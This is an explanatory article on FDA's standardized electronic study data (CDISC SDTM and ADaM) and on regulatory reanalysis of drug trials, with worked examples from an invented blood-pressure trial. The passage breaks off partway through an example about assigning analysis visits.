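# Standardized electronic study data and FDA reanalysis of drug trials

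## What FDA receives from a drug trial, and what reanalysis means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. It bases this decision largely on clinical trials, experiments in which some people take the new medicine and others usually take a placebo or an existing treatment. The sponsor, normally the company that hopes to sell the drug, plans the trials, pays for them and analyses the results. FDA requires the sponsor to submit data on each participant so that FDA's own physicians and statisticians can recompute the results instead of relying on the sponsor's report. For studies that started after 17 December 2016, these data must follow common electronic standards, so that a reviewer who has learned to read one submission can read the next.

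Sponsors file several types of application with FDA. A sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) for clearance to test an unapproved drug in people, and a new drug application (NDA) for permission to market it. A biologics license application (BLA) serves the same purpose as an NDA for products that come from living sources, such as vaccines and antibodies. The maker of a generic copy files an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA), which relies on FDA's earlier findings about the original drug, so the company can skip most of the trials. Two FDA centers review these applications. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles ordinary drugs and many therapeutic proteins, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. Both now use the same technical advice on data, FDA's *Study Data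 Technical Conformance Guide* (2025).

### From a patient's visit to a study report

In a hypothetical trial of a pill for high blood pressure, the sponsor first writes a protocol, which specifies who may enter, what they take and what the trial will measure. It also writes a statistical analysis plan, which sets out the calculations in detail before anyone at the company knows which treatment did better. Physicians at several hospitals, called clinical investigators, recruit and treat the participants. Sponsors often pay a contract research organization to run part of the work.

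At a participant's week 12 visit, a nurse measures a systolic blood pressure of 146 and records it in the chart. The site enters the number on the case report form (CRF) and sends the form to the sponsor. The sponsor's staff load the data into a database and query values that look wrong. Statisticians then build an analysis dataset, which contains the measurements and calculated columns, such as each person's change in pressure since the start. A program reduces that dataset to a table of averages, which goes into the study report.

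FDA named several of these layers in the preamble to its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* (1985), a major revision of its rules, because many commenters on the draft had confused them. "Raw data" are the investigator's own records, such as charts, x-rays, laboratory results and physician's notes, which stay at the hospital. The case report form contains what the investigator sends to the sponsor, then 5 to 50 pages for each patient. An application often covered 1,000 to 3,000 patients, so the forms alone could total 5,000 to 150,000 pages. Tabulations list the same numbers by patient in rows and columns, and one or two pages might hold every blood pressure reading in a study. Summaries are narrative reports with averages and graphs.

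FDA reanalyzes tabulated data rather than patients' original records. If a nurse misread a dial or a site invented a visit, recalculating from the tabulations is unlikely to prove it. FDA relied on inspections for that. In 1985, its investigators routinely selected two or more critical studies in each application and compared the case report forms with the hospital's records.

### Four ways to recompute a result

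People use the word "reanalysis" for several different exercises, and they make different demands on the data.

A reviewer can repeat the sponsor's calculation, which requires the analysis dataset and an exact account of the method, ideally the program itself. If the sponsor reports that the pill lowered pressure by 8 points more than placebo, the reviewer runs the same model on the same rows and should get 8. A different result reveals a programming error or a report that doesn't correspond to the submitted data. Getting 8 again proves little, because the sponsor made every decision that went into the dataset.

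To test those decisions, the reviewer has to rebuild the analysis dataset, which requires the data as collected and the sponsor's rule for every calculated column. Suppose our participant had a reading of 160 at the screening visit and 154 on the morning of the first dose. If "baseline" means the last reading before treatment, the pressure fell by 8 by week 12. If it means the average of the two readings, 157, the pressure fell by 11. Without the rule, the reviewer can't tell an error from a legitimate choice. Sometimes the most important choice is which patients to count. FDA pointed out in 1985 that the case for an antibiotic depends largely on which patients the sponsor included in the analysis and which it left out. Those are often close judgments that a tabulation cannot readily show, so reviewers might need the forms themselves.

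The reviewer may instead accept the data and apply a different method. For example, some participants will have quit before week 12. The sponsor might carry each one's last reading forward to week 12, while a reviewer might estimate the missing readings from similar patients who stayed, or count everyone who quit as a failure. To compare these methods, the reviewer needs data on everyone who entered the trial, including the date and reason for each departure. The reviewer also needs the protocol and analysis plan, which show whether the sponsor chose its method before seeing the results. Reviewers may also be tempted to choose a method after seeing the results. Anyone who tries ten methods will probably find one that disagrees, so a different answer is a reason to ask why the method matters so much, but does not by itself refute the sponsor's result.

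The last exercise is to pool several trials. Suppose a drug injures the liver of one person in 1,000. A trial with 300 people on the drug has only about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), while ten such trials together have about a 95 percent chance. Subgroups of patients pose a similar problem. Hudson, Becnel and colleagues, a group that includes Rebecca Kush, the founder of the main standards body in this field, argue that adequate directions for relevant subgroups require assessing aggregated data from multiple trials, and that common standards make this easier. They have an interest in the conclusion, but the practical point is hard to dispute, because a pooled dataset needs each measurement to have the same name, unit and codes in every trial. It also needs identifiers that prevent a person who took part in two studies from being counted twice.

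A patient reviewer with good documentation can repeat a calculation, rebuild a dataset or change a method in whatever layout the sponsor chose, but pooling data from several trials requires first converting them all to one layout.

### The rule that put patient data in every application

Until 1985 FDA required sponsors to submit every case report form. Particular numbers were hard to find among so many forms, so most sponsors voluntarily submitted tabulations as well. In the 1985 revision FDA made tabulations the main object of review and required sponsors to routinely submit forms only for patients who died or who dropped out because of an adverse event. Reviewers could ask for more, and FDA expected to request complete sets of forms for the most critical studies. Even so, it estimated that the number of forms submitted would fall by about 75 percent.

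Some commenters on the proposal, including consumer groups, feared that fewer forms would let unsafe drugs through. Some in industry wanted to drop the tabulations too and send only summaries. Several commenters objected to listing "every datum" on each patient so that FDA could reanalyse what the applicant had already analysed. They thought FDA could work from averages for categories of patients, which were good enough for scientific journals. FDA refused, answering that a summary is an interpretive document and that the writer's judgment always shapes the selection of data in it. It said reviewers needed the underlying data for a "thoroughly independent and objective review." FDA did let applicants leave out tabulations that it agreed in advance were not pertinent.

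That bargain is still law, at section 314.50(f) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, requires tabulations of "the data on each patient in each study," with the same exception for data FDA agrees are not pertinent. It also requires case report forms for patients who died or dropped out because of an adverse event, including those on placebo, since a reviewer needs to know how many people died without the drug to judge whether it caused a death. For each controlled study pertinent to the proposed use, the applicant must also supply the protocol and a description of the statistical analyses. If the director of the reviewing division asks for more forms or tabulations and the applicant takes more than 30 days to send them, FDA may extend the review.

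The rule contains almost no instructions on how to lay out the data. Applicants are invited to meet with FDA beforehand to discuss "the presentation and format" of the supporting information. Sponsors therefore had to provide patient-level data but could arrange them almost any way they liked.

### One computer for each drug

When applications were on paper, that freedom caused less trouble than their bulk did. In 1995, FDA described applications arriving in trucks. A medical reviewer with a question about one patient sent a written request to a central document room and might wait a day or more for the record. Requests to rework a statistic often went back to the sponsor, which could add days or weeks and meant that the company under review was in effect doing part of the reanalysis.

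To address this problem, FDA began to encourage sponsors to file computer-assisted new drug applications, or CANDAs. Sponsors supplied the computer equipment, and early FDA guidance, open for comment until March 1989, told them to be ready to discuss the logistics of installing it, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. The number of filings grew quickly from a low base. In Pink Sheet's *Computer-Assisted Filings Represent 10% of FDA's Annual NDA Workload*, the manager in charge at CDER recalled two to four such filings a year only a couple of years earlier. FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, later set a goal of automating all NDA reviews by 1995, according to Pink Sheet's *NDA Review Resource Management/Scheduling System Is Under Consideration by FDA Commissioner Kessler*.

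In 1995, FDA described how this affected reviewers' offices. Each sponsor organized its data on disks and brought in its own hardware and software, so a single office might hold several computers, each usable for only one drug. Until shortly before then, each member of a review team, typically up to four people, had needed a separate machine for the same application. A reviewer who suspected that two blood pressure drugs both caused fainting, for example, would have had all the data in electronic form. But the reviewer would still have had to learn two query systems, with the first being little help in learning the second, find where each company kept its adverse events and what it called them, and line up the answers by hand.

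FDA did not estimate the hours spent this way. It reported that between 1991 and 1994 it approved computer-assisted applications in 18.4 months on average, compared with about 24.6 months for paper ones. The gap suggests that electronic data helped even in private layouts, though sponsors chose whether to file by computer, and those that did may well have sent better applications. The volume of data also explains why FDA persisted. One FDA staff member estimated that safety data alone could fill 100,000 spreadsheet cells for a single patient, or 300 million for a drug tested in 3,000 people.

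FDA first tried to standardize the computers used for these applications. Early in fiscal year 1995 it published a preferred configuration, and it told Congress that it would supply the hardware, software and support for submissions that fitted it. Sponsors of those submissions no longer had to provide computers, only their data, search routines, algorithms and instructions. Each company still arranged its data in its own way.

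### The 1999 guidance and the start of CDISC

Over the next few years, FDA moved from accepting computers to accepting electronic files. According to FDA's chronology, it opened a public docket in March 1997 listing the kinds of records its units could accept electronically, and that September it published guidance on electronic case report forms and tabulations. *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (FDA, 1999), published that January, covered complete applications. CDER began accepting such applications electronically on 1 February, according to *Docket 925-0251- Update Transmittal* (Isom, 1999).

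The 1999 guidance was not binding, and sponsors could still submit all or part of an application on paper. For electronic submissions, FDA specified a set of folders, including one for case report tabulations, and asked for a data definition table explaining the contents of each dataset. An appendix gave examples of what specific clinical datasets could contain. FDA also warned that it might refuse to file an application if the electronic part was "illegible, uninterpretable, or otherwise clearly inadequate." A reviewer could now open the files on an FDA desktop and look up what a column meant, but the columns could still differ from one sponsor to the next.

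Meanwhile, in mid-1997, two newcomers from the technology side, Bron Kisler and Tom Tunstall, asked Rebecca Kush what data standards the pharmaceutical industry had. By her account in Reuters Events' *CDISC an industry consortium dedicated to establishing clinical trial data standards*, she laughed. The nearest thing was SAS, the statistical software into which every company eventually put its data for FDA. The three held a conference session, where the audience objected that they could not get standards even within their own companies. The organizers still gathered 25 people, meeting in Washington so that FDA staff could attend, and the group became the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC).

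It then floundered for almost a year. Half of the people working on data models cared about what FDA would receive, while the other half sold technology and wanted a format for collecting data, and the two groups barely talked to each other. Kush took charge of the vendors, and Dave Christiansen and Wayne Kubick took charge of the submissions group, which built on FDA's new guidance. Kush thought earlier efforts had failed because they started with the names of variables, which nobody could agree on. The submissions group started instead with metadata, or information about the data. A company could call a variable whatever it liked as long as it attached a description so that FDA knew what it had received. About 20 people, most of them from drug companies, used this approach to draw up models for the safety data in a submission, and presented them to FDA.

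Until February 2000 CDISC ran on volunteers and, in Kush's words, didn't have "a penny in the bank." It incorporated that month, and by October it had 33 corporate sponsors. Kush credited the change in companies' attitudes partly to mergers, which had shown them what it cost to combine two private data models. FDA staff could observe CDISC's teams and act as liaisons but could not join them, Kush and her colleague Frank Newby later told Applied Clinical Trials.

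The early compromise on names made agreement possible but limited what a reviewer could do with the data. A reviewer can read one trial in a company's own layout if a good description is attached, but ten trials from ten companies still need converting before anyone can pool them. To make pooling easier, the companies eventually had to accept common names and structures, which they did in SDTM, CDISC's model for collected data.

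## Datasets of what was collected: SDTM

CDISC released SDTM in 2004, according to *A Little Bit of This and That* (Quick, 2025). The standard consists of a general model, which lists the columns that datasets may contain, and an implementation guide, the SDTMIG, which applies the model to trials in people. The guide divides the data into domains, each a dataset on one kind of observation, such as vital signs or adverse events. Each version of the guide goes with one version of the model, so sponsors usually name both, for example model 2.0 with guide 3.4.

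SDTM covers the data that sites, laboratories and patients recorded. Values that the sponsor calculates from these records for its analyses mostly belong under a second standard, ADaM.

### Interventions, events and findings

The model sorts most observations about a participant into three classes. Interventions are treatments a person receives, such as the study drug or an aspirin for a headache. Events are things that happen to the person, such as a fall, a hospital stay or withdrawal from the trial. Findings are the results of planned tests and questions, such as a blood pressure reading or a reply on a questionnaire. The Demographics (DM) dataset falls outside the three classes and has one row per participant, with age, sex and treatment arm.

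All domains in a class draw on the same set of columns, and only the prefix changes. The row number, --SEQ in the model, becomes VSSEQ in vital signs and AESEQ in adverse events. A reviewer who can read blood pressure data can therefore read unfamiliar kinds of findings. Kelly (2026), in *SDTMIG v4.0*, gives an example from an endoscopy in which ulcers covered 11.2 percent of the stomach wall. It uses the same columns for the test, result, unit and date as a blood pressure reading.

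Identifier variables give the study (STUDYID), the person (USUBJID) and a row number that is unique for that person within the domain. The topic variable names the treatment, event or test. Timing variables give visits and dates. Most of the other columns are qualifiers, which give details of the observation, such as the result of a test, the dose of a drug or the severity of an event.

Suppose a participant reports that she "passed out in the shower." The adverse event row records those words in AETERM, the topic variable, and the standard term "Syncope" in AEDECOD. Another column, AESER, shows whether the event was serious. If it was, the row should also show why, for instance because she was hospitalized. FDA complains that sponsors often leave out the reason even when the site entered it on the form.

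"Syncope" comes from MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms that sponsors use for adverse events. CDISC publishes its own controlled terminology for much of the other data, so systolic pressure has the code SYSBP in every study. A reviewer who suspects two drugs of causing fainting can search the same column for the same word in both applications. The search can still miss cases, because sponsors' coders may choose different terms for an entry such as "dizzy, nearly blacked out", but the reviewer can check the coded terms against the original words.

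Programs match these terms literally, so small differences matter. Quick noticed that FDA's guide told sponsors to enter "FDA Tech Spec" where CDISC's list has "FDA Technical Specification," and the guide's December 2025 edition still does. The lists also change often. Quick describes a sponsor that uses the December 2023 list and finds that one of its questionnaires appears only in the September 2024 list. Sponsors in this position once had to move the whole study to the newer list or treat the questionnaire's items as nonstandard. They can now use both lists and record in the define file, the machine-readable description of the datasets, where each list applies.

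### Patient 1042

Take an invented trial, BP301, which compares a blood pressure pill with placebo. The sites measure each participant's pressure just before the first dose, at week 4 and at week 8. Patient 1042 has a systolic pressure of 150 at baseline and 138 at week 4, and misses week 8. The case report form contains these entries:

| Visit | Attended? | Date | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Reason not done |
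|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | 8 Sep 2025 | 150 | |
| Week 4 | Yes | 6 Oct 2025 | 138 | |
| Week 8 | No | | | Patient away |

In the vital signs domain (VS), the sponsor turns them into three rows:

| USUBJID | VSSEQ | VSTESTCD | VSORRES | VSORRESU | VSSTRESN | VSSTAT | VSREASND | VISIT | VSDTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP301-1042 | 1 | SYSBP | 150 | mmHg | 150 | | | BASELINE | 2025-09-08 |
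| BP301-1042 | 2 | SYSBP | 138 | mmHg | 138 | | | WEEK 4 | 2025-10-06 |
| BP301-1042 | 3 | SYSBP | | | | NOT DONE | PATIENT AWAY | WEEK 8 | |

A real dataset would have more rows and more columns, including STUDYID and the full name of the test. If the nurse took systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse at a visit, the form might show them on one line, but VS has a separate row for each.

The result appears twice. VSORRES holds it as the site entered it, with the unit in VSORRESU, and VSSTRESN holds it as a number in the study's standard unit. The two agree for patient 1042. A weight of 165 pounds, which also goes in VS, would stay 165 in VSORRES and become 74.8 kilograms in VSSTRESN. A reviewer can average the VSSTRESN values across countries and use VSORRES to check the conversion.

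In the week 8 row, the result is blank, VSSTAT contains "NOT DONE" and VSREASND gives the reason. Without that row, a reviewer could not tell whether the patient missed the measurement or the sponsor lost it. FDA describes a similar approach for questionnaire items that a patient skips because an earlier answer made them irrelevant, unless the questionnaire's developer instructs otherwise. For drug levels in blood, it asks for a row for every planned sample, with a reason if there is no result.

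These rows are easy to create if the form has a box for "not done," as ours does. Otherwise someone has to add them afterwards, and Quick points out that SDTM datasets don't normally include added rows for data that nobody collected. FDA nonetheless asks for them in one of its specifications, which covers what patients in cancer trials report about their own symptoms and functioning. Quick suggests marking the added rows so that a reviewer can tell them apart from answers the patients gave.

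Patient 1042's missed visit should also appear in the subject visits (SV) domain. FDA prefers SV to be a single dataset that lists every scheduled visit, whether or not it took place, and any unscheduled visits.

None of these rows contains the 12-point fall from baseline to week 4, which the sponsor calculates later for its analysis. VS can include a flag that marks the 150 as the last reading before the first dose, but the sponsor may define baseline differently in its analysis.

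### One identifier for each person

The vital signs rows also leave out whether patient 1042 took the pill or the placebo. The treatment arm is in DM, and SDTM does not let sponsors repeat it in the adverse event domain. To compare faints on the pill with faints on placebo, a reviewer has to use USUBJID to match each person's adverse event records to their arm in DM.

Each participant has two identifiers. SUBJID, here 1042, identifies the person within a study. USUBJID identifies the person across all studies of the product, and FDA wants it to be identical in all datasets, including analysis datasets. If patient 1042 later enters BP302, a long-term study for people who took the pill in BP301, the sponsor may assign a new SUBJID, say 2017. The USUBJID remains BP301-1042, even though its prefix refers to the earlier study.

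This matters when a reviewer pools the two studies. Suppose 300 people took the pill in BP301, 200 of them continued into BP302, and six had a liver injury during either study. The correct rate is 6 in 300, or 2 percent. If the sponsor gave everyone a new USUBJID in BP302, the reviewer's program would count 500 people and report 1.2 percent. It would also measure the time to each injury in BP302 from the start of that study, so an injury after a year on the drug might look like one after a month.

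Small differences in the text have the same effect. FDA describes applications in which identifiers seemed to match across datasets, but those in some datasets had extra zeros at the front or elsewhere. A program treats BP301-1042 and BP301-01042 as two people. If the second form appears in the adverse event data, the program either drops that patient's faint or lists it without a treatment, depending on how the reviewer wrote the match. FDA also tells sponsors not to add spaces before or after the identifier, because spaces are even harder to see on a screen. It calls faulty USUBJIDs a common error, and sponsors often have to resubmit their data because of them.

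Even a correct USUBJID identifies a person only within the trials of one product. Someone who joins trials of two companies' drugs will normally have two USUBJIDs, and nothing in either application links them.

### The planned study as data

A reviewer needs to know the trial's plan to see that patient 1042 should have had a reading at week 8. The protocol describes the plan in prose, and the trial design datasets restate it as rows listing the treatment arms, the periods that make up each arm, the scheduled visits and the entry criteria. For BP301, the visits dataset would show baseline, week 4 and week 8. The subject elements domain (SE) records when each participant entered and left each period, so a program can compare what happened with what was planned.

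Another of these datasets, the trial summary (TS), has a row for each general fact about the study, including the versions of SDTM the sponsor used. It also gives the study start date, which FDA defines as the earliest date anyone who enrolled gave informed consent. That date determines which standards the sponsor must follow.

### Data with no place in the standard

CDISC does not allow sponsors to add columns of their own to a standard domain. Suppose the BP301 form also asks for the size of the cuff and how many minutes the patient sat before the reading, and VS has no column for either. The sponsor puts the answers in a separate dataset of supplemental qualifiers, SUPPVS:

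| USUBJID | IDVAR | IDVARVAL | QNAM | QVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP301-1042 | VSSEQ | 1 | VSCUFF | LARGE |
| BP301-1042 | VSSEQ | 1 | VSREST | 5 |
| BP301-1042 | VSSEQ | 2 | VSCUFF | LARGE |
| BP301-1042 | VSSEQ | 2 | VSREST | 10 |

The first row means the cuff size was "large" for this patient's VS row number 1. Almost any extra fact fits this layout, but it is awkward to use. To find out whether five minutes of rest gave higher readings than ten, a reviewer has to turn the rows into columns, convert the minutes from text to numbers and attach them to the readings. The sponsor also made up the names VSCUFF and VSREST, so another company may use different names for the same things. FDA tells sponsors to use supplemental qualifiers only for key data that fit nowhere else, and generally not for variables that support key analyses.

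When SDTM has no domain for a kind of observation, the sponsor can create a custom one with the columns of the nearest class. FDA asks the sponsor to check first that no existing domain fits, and to explain the new one in the reviewer's guide, a document that accompanies the datasets. Sometimes CDISC has already written most of the specification. Its guide to QT studies, which test whether a drug disturbs the heart's electrical cycle, describes a QT domain that follows the conventions for findings. According to Quick, CDISC drafted the guide in 2014, and the domain was still not part of SDTM in 2025. Sponsors that follow the CDISC guide will at least produce similar datasets, which may not happen if each designs its own domain.

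### Where FDA departs from CDISC

CDISC writes the standard, but FDA gives its own instructions in the *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide*, which is nonbinding and changes often. The points below come from the December 2025 edition. FDA has since published newer editions, most recently in June 2026.

One departure from CDISC's guide, which FDA acknowledges, concerns people who sign up for a trial but fail the entry tests. If the sponsor includes them in DM, FDA wants the treatment arm columns left blank, not filled with "Screen Failure". Otherwise, a program that counts people by arm would count screen failures as a third group in BP301, alongside pill and placebo. If the sponsor assigned someone to the pill but they never took it, the planned arm is filled in and the actual arm is blank.

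FDA also wants laboratory results in both SI (international) units and the conventional units that American physicians use. The SI results should go in the standard laboratory domain, LB, and the conventional ones in a custom domain, LC. For example, a creatinine level, which is a measure of kidney function, might be 88.4 micromoles per liter in LB and 1.0 milligrams per deciliter in LC. Ideally the laboratory provides both figures, so the sponsor doesn't have to convert them.

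Sponsors can usually meet that request by copying LB's structure. People who enroll more than once in the same study are harder to accommodate, because DM allows only one row per person. FDA asks for the primary enrollment in DM and the others in a custom domain with a similar structure. It also asks for SUBJID in related domains to show which enrollment each row belongs to, even though this may cause validation errors. Quick notes that DM belongs to a category in which CDISC's model does not allow custom domains. A sponsor that follows FDA's request therefore breaks CDISC's rules and has to explain why in the reviewer's guide. Because FDA did not specify which columns to include or how to fill them, as Quick also notes, two sponsors could both comply and still submit different datasets.

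In many trials, a committee of independent physicians adjudicates reported events, deciding, for example, whether an event was a heart attack. The committee may disagree with the hospital, and a drug's apparent benefit can depend on whose answer the sponsor counts. FDA says there are "no existing standards or best practices" for adjudication data. It asks sponsors to discuss their approach with the reviewing division and to keep the committee's decisions distinguishable from the data as originally collected. FDA's statement is somewhat too bleak, since PHUSE, an industry group, proposed a layout in 2019, and according to Kelly, FDA described a similar structure in its own specification for trials in a liver disease, though neither is a general standard.

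### The required version and SDTM 3.0

FDA now requires SDTM 2.0 with version 3.4 of the implementation guide. It began supporting them on 13 December 2023, set a transition date of 15 March 2024 and required them from 15 March 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Data Standards; Support and Requirement Begins for the Clinical Data Interchange Standards* (2023). The requirement covers NDAs, ANDAs, certain BLAs and certain INDs. A new version is mandatory only for studies that start at least 12 months after the transition date, according to a summary of the rule by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). FDA did not change its list of supported standards in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Action Plan* (2026).

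CDISC put SDTM 3.0 and version 4.0 of the guide out for public review in February 2026. Comments were due on 6 April, with the final release expected later in the year, according to Cytel's *SDTM IG 4.0 and SDTM 3.0* (2026). The largest change would replace supplemental qualifiers with datasets that have a column for each extra variable. Patient 1042's four rows in SUPPVS would become two in a dataset called NSVS:

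| USUBJID | IDVAR | IDVARVLN | VSCUFF | VSREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP301-1042 | VSSEQ | 1 | LARGE | 5 |
| BP301-1042 | VSSEQ | 2 | LARGE | 10 |

The minutes can now be stored as numbers, and a reviewer can attach the new columns to VS without rearranging anything. Kelly notes that many companies already store their data this way and take the extra columns out for submission. Sponsors would lose some flexibility, because each row must belong to exactly one row in the main domain. Cytel notes that under the current standard, a single supplemental entry can apply to a group of rows. The sponsor would still choose the names VSCUFF and VSREST, so the new layout does little to help with pooling.

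SDTM 3.0 and the new guide would also settle some of the disputes with FDA. A new DC domain would list every screening and enrollment for each person, and SUBJID could appear wherever it is needed. In CDISC's example, the arm is blank for failed screenings and a separate column gives the reason. A new EA domain would hold adjudicators' decisions. In Kelly's example, two adjudicators assess whether a patient had an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Each judgment has its own row, and a flag marks the ones the committee accepted. The sponsor leaves the original adverse event record unchanged, so a reviewer can count events as originally reported or as adjudicated. The LC domain was still awaiting approval from CDISC's leadership in March 2026.

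In one change, CDISC would loosen the standard by no longer tying the race column in DM to a fixed list of five categories. The list came from FDA and suited the United States better than other countries. Sponsors would use the categories of whichever regulator receives the data, and record separately what was asked on the form. An application to FDA could still use FDA's categories, but those in a dataset for Japan might not match them.

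FDA assessed drafts of the new model and guide during 2025, according to its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026). FDA must add them to its list and announce the dates before it can require them. If it gives the usual 12 months after the transition date, trials that start in the meantime can still use version 3.4, and reviewers will receive data in both layouts for years.

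## Datasets for computing results: ADaM

Suppose a reviewer has only the SDTM datasets from trial BP301 and wants to know how much the pill had lowered systolic pressure by week 8. The reviewer has to get each person's treatment arm from DM, choose a baseline reading and subtract it from the week 8 reading. The reviewer also has to decide how to handle people like patient 1042, who has no week 8 reading, and whether to count people who never took a dose. The sponsor made all these decisions when it wrote the study report, but SDTM has few places to record them. Most of its domains don't repeat a person's arm, age, sex or race, show which analyses include that person, or hold values that the sponsor estimated for missing data.

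CDISC's Analysis Data Model (ADaM) is the standard for datasets that contain the outcome of those decisions. Sponsors build ADaM datasets from the SDTM datasets and use them to compute the tables in the study report. CDISC released version 2.1 of the model on 17 December 2009, according to SAS's *CDISC ADaM 2.1*. Since then, CDISC has mostly revised the implementation guide (ADaMIG). Version 1.3 of the guide came out on 29 November 2021 alongside SDTM 2.0, according to Cytel's *CDISC SDTM and ADaM* (2021). It is still based on version 2.1 of the model.

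### Ready for analysis

ADaM's central requirement is that datasets be "analysis-ready", meaning that a statistician can compute a result with little further programming and without rearranging the data. For the main result in BP301, a reviewer would select the week 8 rows for systolic pressure, keep only the people the sponsor included in the analysis, and average one column for each arm. Some results take more steps, such as a table of adverse events, which usually counts people at several levels, from all nervous system disorders down to fainting.

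*ADaM Conformance Rules* (Ghazaryan, 2025) lists the other principles, which require datasets to be clear and unambiguous, work with standard software, include metadata that explain them, and let a reader trace values back to their source. Ghazaryan treats these principles as mandatory and the detailed rules as more flexible. A sponsor may break a rule about columns by explaining why, as long as the dataset still meets the principles. A dataset that nobody can trace to its source does not qualify as ADaM, even if it passes every automated check.

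ADaM does not prescribe the analysis. On its *ADaM* page, CDISC states that sponsors should not have to change their analysis and reporting to fit the datasets, and it lists reproducing results and reusing programs among the benefits. pharmaverse (2026), a collection of free R packages for the industry, includes ADaM test datasets that its developers built from SDTM test data with template scripts. Such scripts can be reused because the columns have the same names from trial to trial, though their contents may follow different rules. Two sponsors can define baseline differently and both comply with the standard, so a reviewer who wants to pool their trials has to compare the definitions first, or go back to SDTM and apply one rule to both.

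### One row for each person

FDA asks for a subject-level analysis dataset (ADSL) for every study in a submission that contains standard analysis data. ADSL has one row per person, with the treatment assignment, age, sex, race, site and country. FDA also wants it to include baseline characteristics from the protocol that could affect the outcome, such as kidney function or, in a vaccine trial, earlier infections. FDA's *Pilot OCE/OOD Safety Team Standard Data Requests* lists variables that the agency's cancer reviewers want in ADSL beyond those CDISC requires. In April 2023, FDA described these specifications as good practice but not mandatory, according to PHUSE's *Data Submission* (2025).

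ADSL also has the population flags, which show whom the sponsor counted in each analysis. These are some of the columns for three participants in BP301:

| USUBJID | TRT01P | AGE | ITTFL | SAFFL | PPROTFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP301-1042 | Pill | 58 | Y | Y | N |
| BP301-1043 | Pill | 64 | Y | N | N |
| BP301-1044 | Placebo | 47 | Y | Y | Y |

TRT01P is the planned treatment. ITTFL marks the intent-to-treat population, which normally includes everyone the sponsor randomly assigned to a treatment. SAFFL marks the safety population, usually everyone who took at least one dose. PPROTFL marks the per-protocol population, people who followed the protocol closely enough to meet the sponsor's criteria. Patient 1043 never took the pill, so he or she counts only in the intent-to-treat population. Patient 1042 took it but missed week 8, and is excluded from the per-protocol population because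 BP301's analysis plan requires a week 8 reading. Some trials also have a full analysis set, flagged by FASFL, which for reasons given in the plan leaves out a few of the people assigned to treatment.

Sponsors copy the flags and other columns needed for an analysis into the other ADaM datasets. If the study report gives the per-protocol result, a reviewer can get the intent-to-treat result by selecting on ITTFL instead of PPROTFL. The reviewer can then easily see whether the drug's benefit depends on leaving out people like patient 1042. The reviewer still has to check the analysis plan, because they can't tell from the "N" in patient 1042's row when the sponsor adopted its rule.

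### One row for each measurement and time

Most measurements go into datasets that use CDISC's basic data structure (BDS). Each row has one value of one parameter for one person, usually at one point in time. The parameter's full name, PARAM, has to include everything needed to interpret the value. Minjoe (2024), in *ADaM Discussion Topics*, gives the example "Supine Systolic Blood Pressure (mmHg)", which combines the position, test and unit from three SDTM columns. If a trial measures people both lying down and standing up, the two sets of readings are separate parameters, so a program that selects one will not include the other.

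In BP301 every reading is taken sitting down, so systolic pressure is a single parameter. Patient 1042's three vital signs rows become these rows in the analysis dataset, ADVS:

| USUBJID | TRTP | PARAMCD | AVISIT | AVAL | BASE | CHG | ABLFL | DTYPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP301-1042 | Pill | SYSBP | Baseline | 150 | 150 | 0 | Y | |
| BP301-1042 | Pill | SYSBP | Week 4 | 138 | 150 | -12 | | |
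| BP301-1042 | Pill | SYSBP | Week 8 | 138 | 150 | -12 | | LOCF |

PARAMCD is a short code for the parameter, and AVISIT is the analysis visit the sponsor assigns to the row. AVAL is the value used in the calculation. BASE repeats the baseline value on every row, and CHG is AVAL minus BASE, here 138 − 150 = −12. ABLFL flags the row that supplied the baseline. A real dataset would also have the population flags and columns that link each row to SDTM.

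### Filling the gap at week 8

Patient 1042's missing week 8 result becomes 138 in ADVS, because BP301's analysis plan fills gaps with a person's last earlier reading. Statisticians call this last observation carried forward, and "LOCF" in the DTYPE column marks the row as derived this way. Without the mark, a reader would think somebody had measured a pressure of 138 at week 8.

Carrying the value forward assumes that patient 1042's pressure stayed the same for four weeks. That may be reasonable for a patient who kept taking the pill while traveling, but it is probably too generous for one who stopped. A reviewer who doubts the assumption can drop every row with an entry in DTYPE and average only the observed readings, or replace the values in those rows with another estimate.

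Certara, a company that makes software for drug development, gives an example in which the sponsor derives two rows for the same person. It defines baseline as the highest value from two visits before treatment and fills the endpoint with the worst value observed. The worst value is the baseline value, 101, so both derived rows contain the same number. DTYPE has an entry on each derived row, which lets a reviewer distinguish these rows from the original measurements.

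A value with an empty DTYPE may be calculated rather than measured, because sponsors leave DTYPE blank when they derive an entirely new parameter, for example by combining systolic and diastolic pressure into an average arterial pressure. Earlier versions of the guide had a column for marking such parameters, PARAMTYP, which CDISC retired in version 1.2. Certara advises sponsors to describe the calculation in the metadata and in the analysis data reviewer's guide (ADRG), which accompanies the ADaM datasets. FDA asks sponsors to explain imputation methods in the same places and to provide the source code behind the main efficacy results.

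### Which baseline, and which visit

The choice of baseline affects CHG in every row. Minjoe illustrates this with four successive values for one person: 10, 15, 5 and 20. If the first value is the baseline, the changes are 0, 5, −5 and 10. If the lowest value is the baseline, they are 5, 10, 0 and 15. A sponsor that needs both can put two sets of rows in one dataset, with a column called BASETYPE to tell them apart. An analysis that doesn't separate the rows by BASETYPE will count every measurement twice.

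According to Kelly, version 4.0 of the SDTM guide would remove the baseline flag from collected data, so the baseline used to compute the results would be marked only in the analysis data.

Visits require similar decisions, since people often come on the wrong day or come twice. Suppose patient 1044 started treatment on 8 September and was due back on 3 November for week 8. The site measured a pressure of 144 on 30 October and, at an extra visit on 5 November, a pressure of 136. BP301's plan accepts readings within a week of the due date and uses the closest one:

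| USUBJID | AVISIT | ADT | ADY | AVAL | ANL01FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP301-1044 | Week 8 | 30 Oct 2025 | 53 | 144 | |
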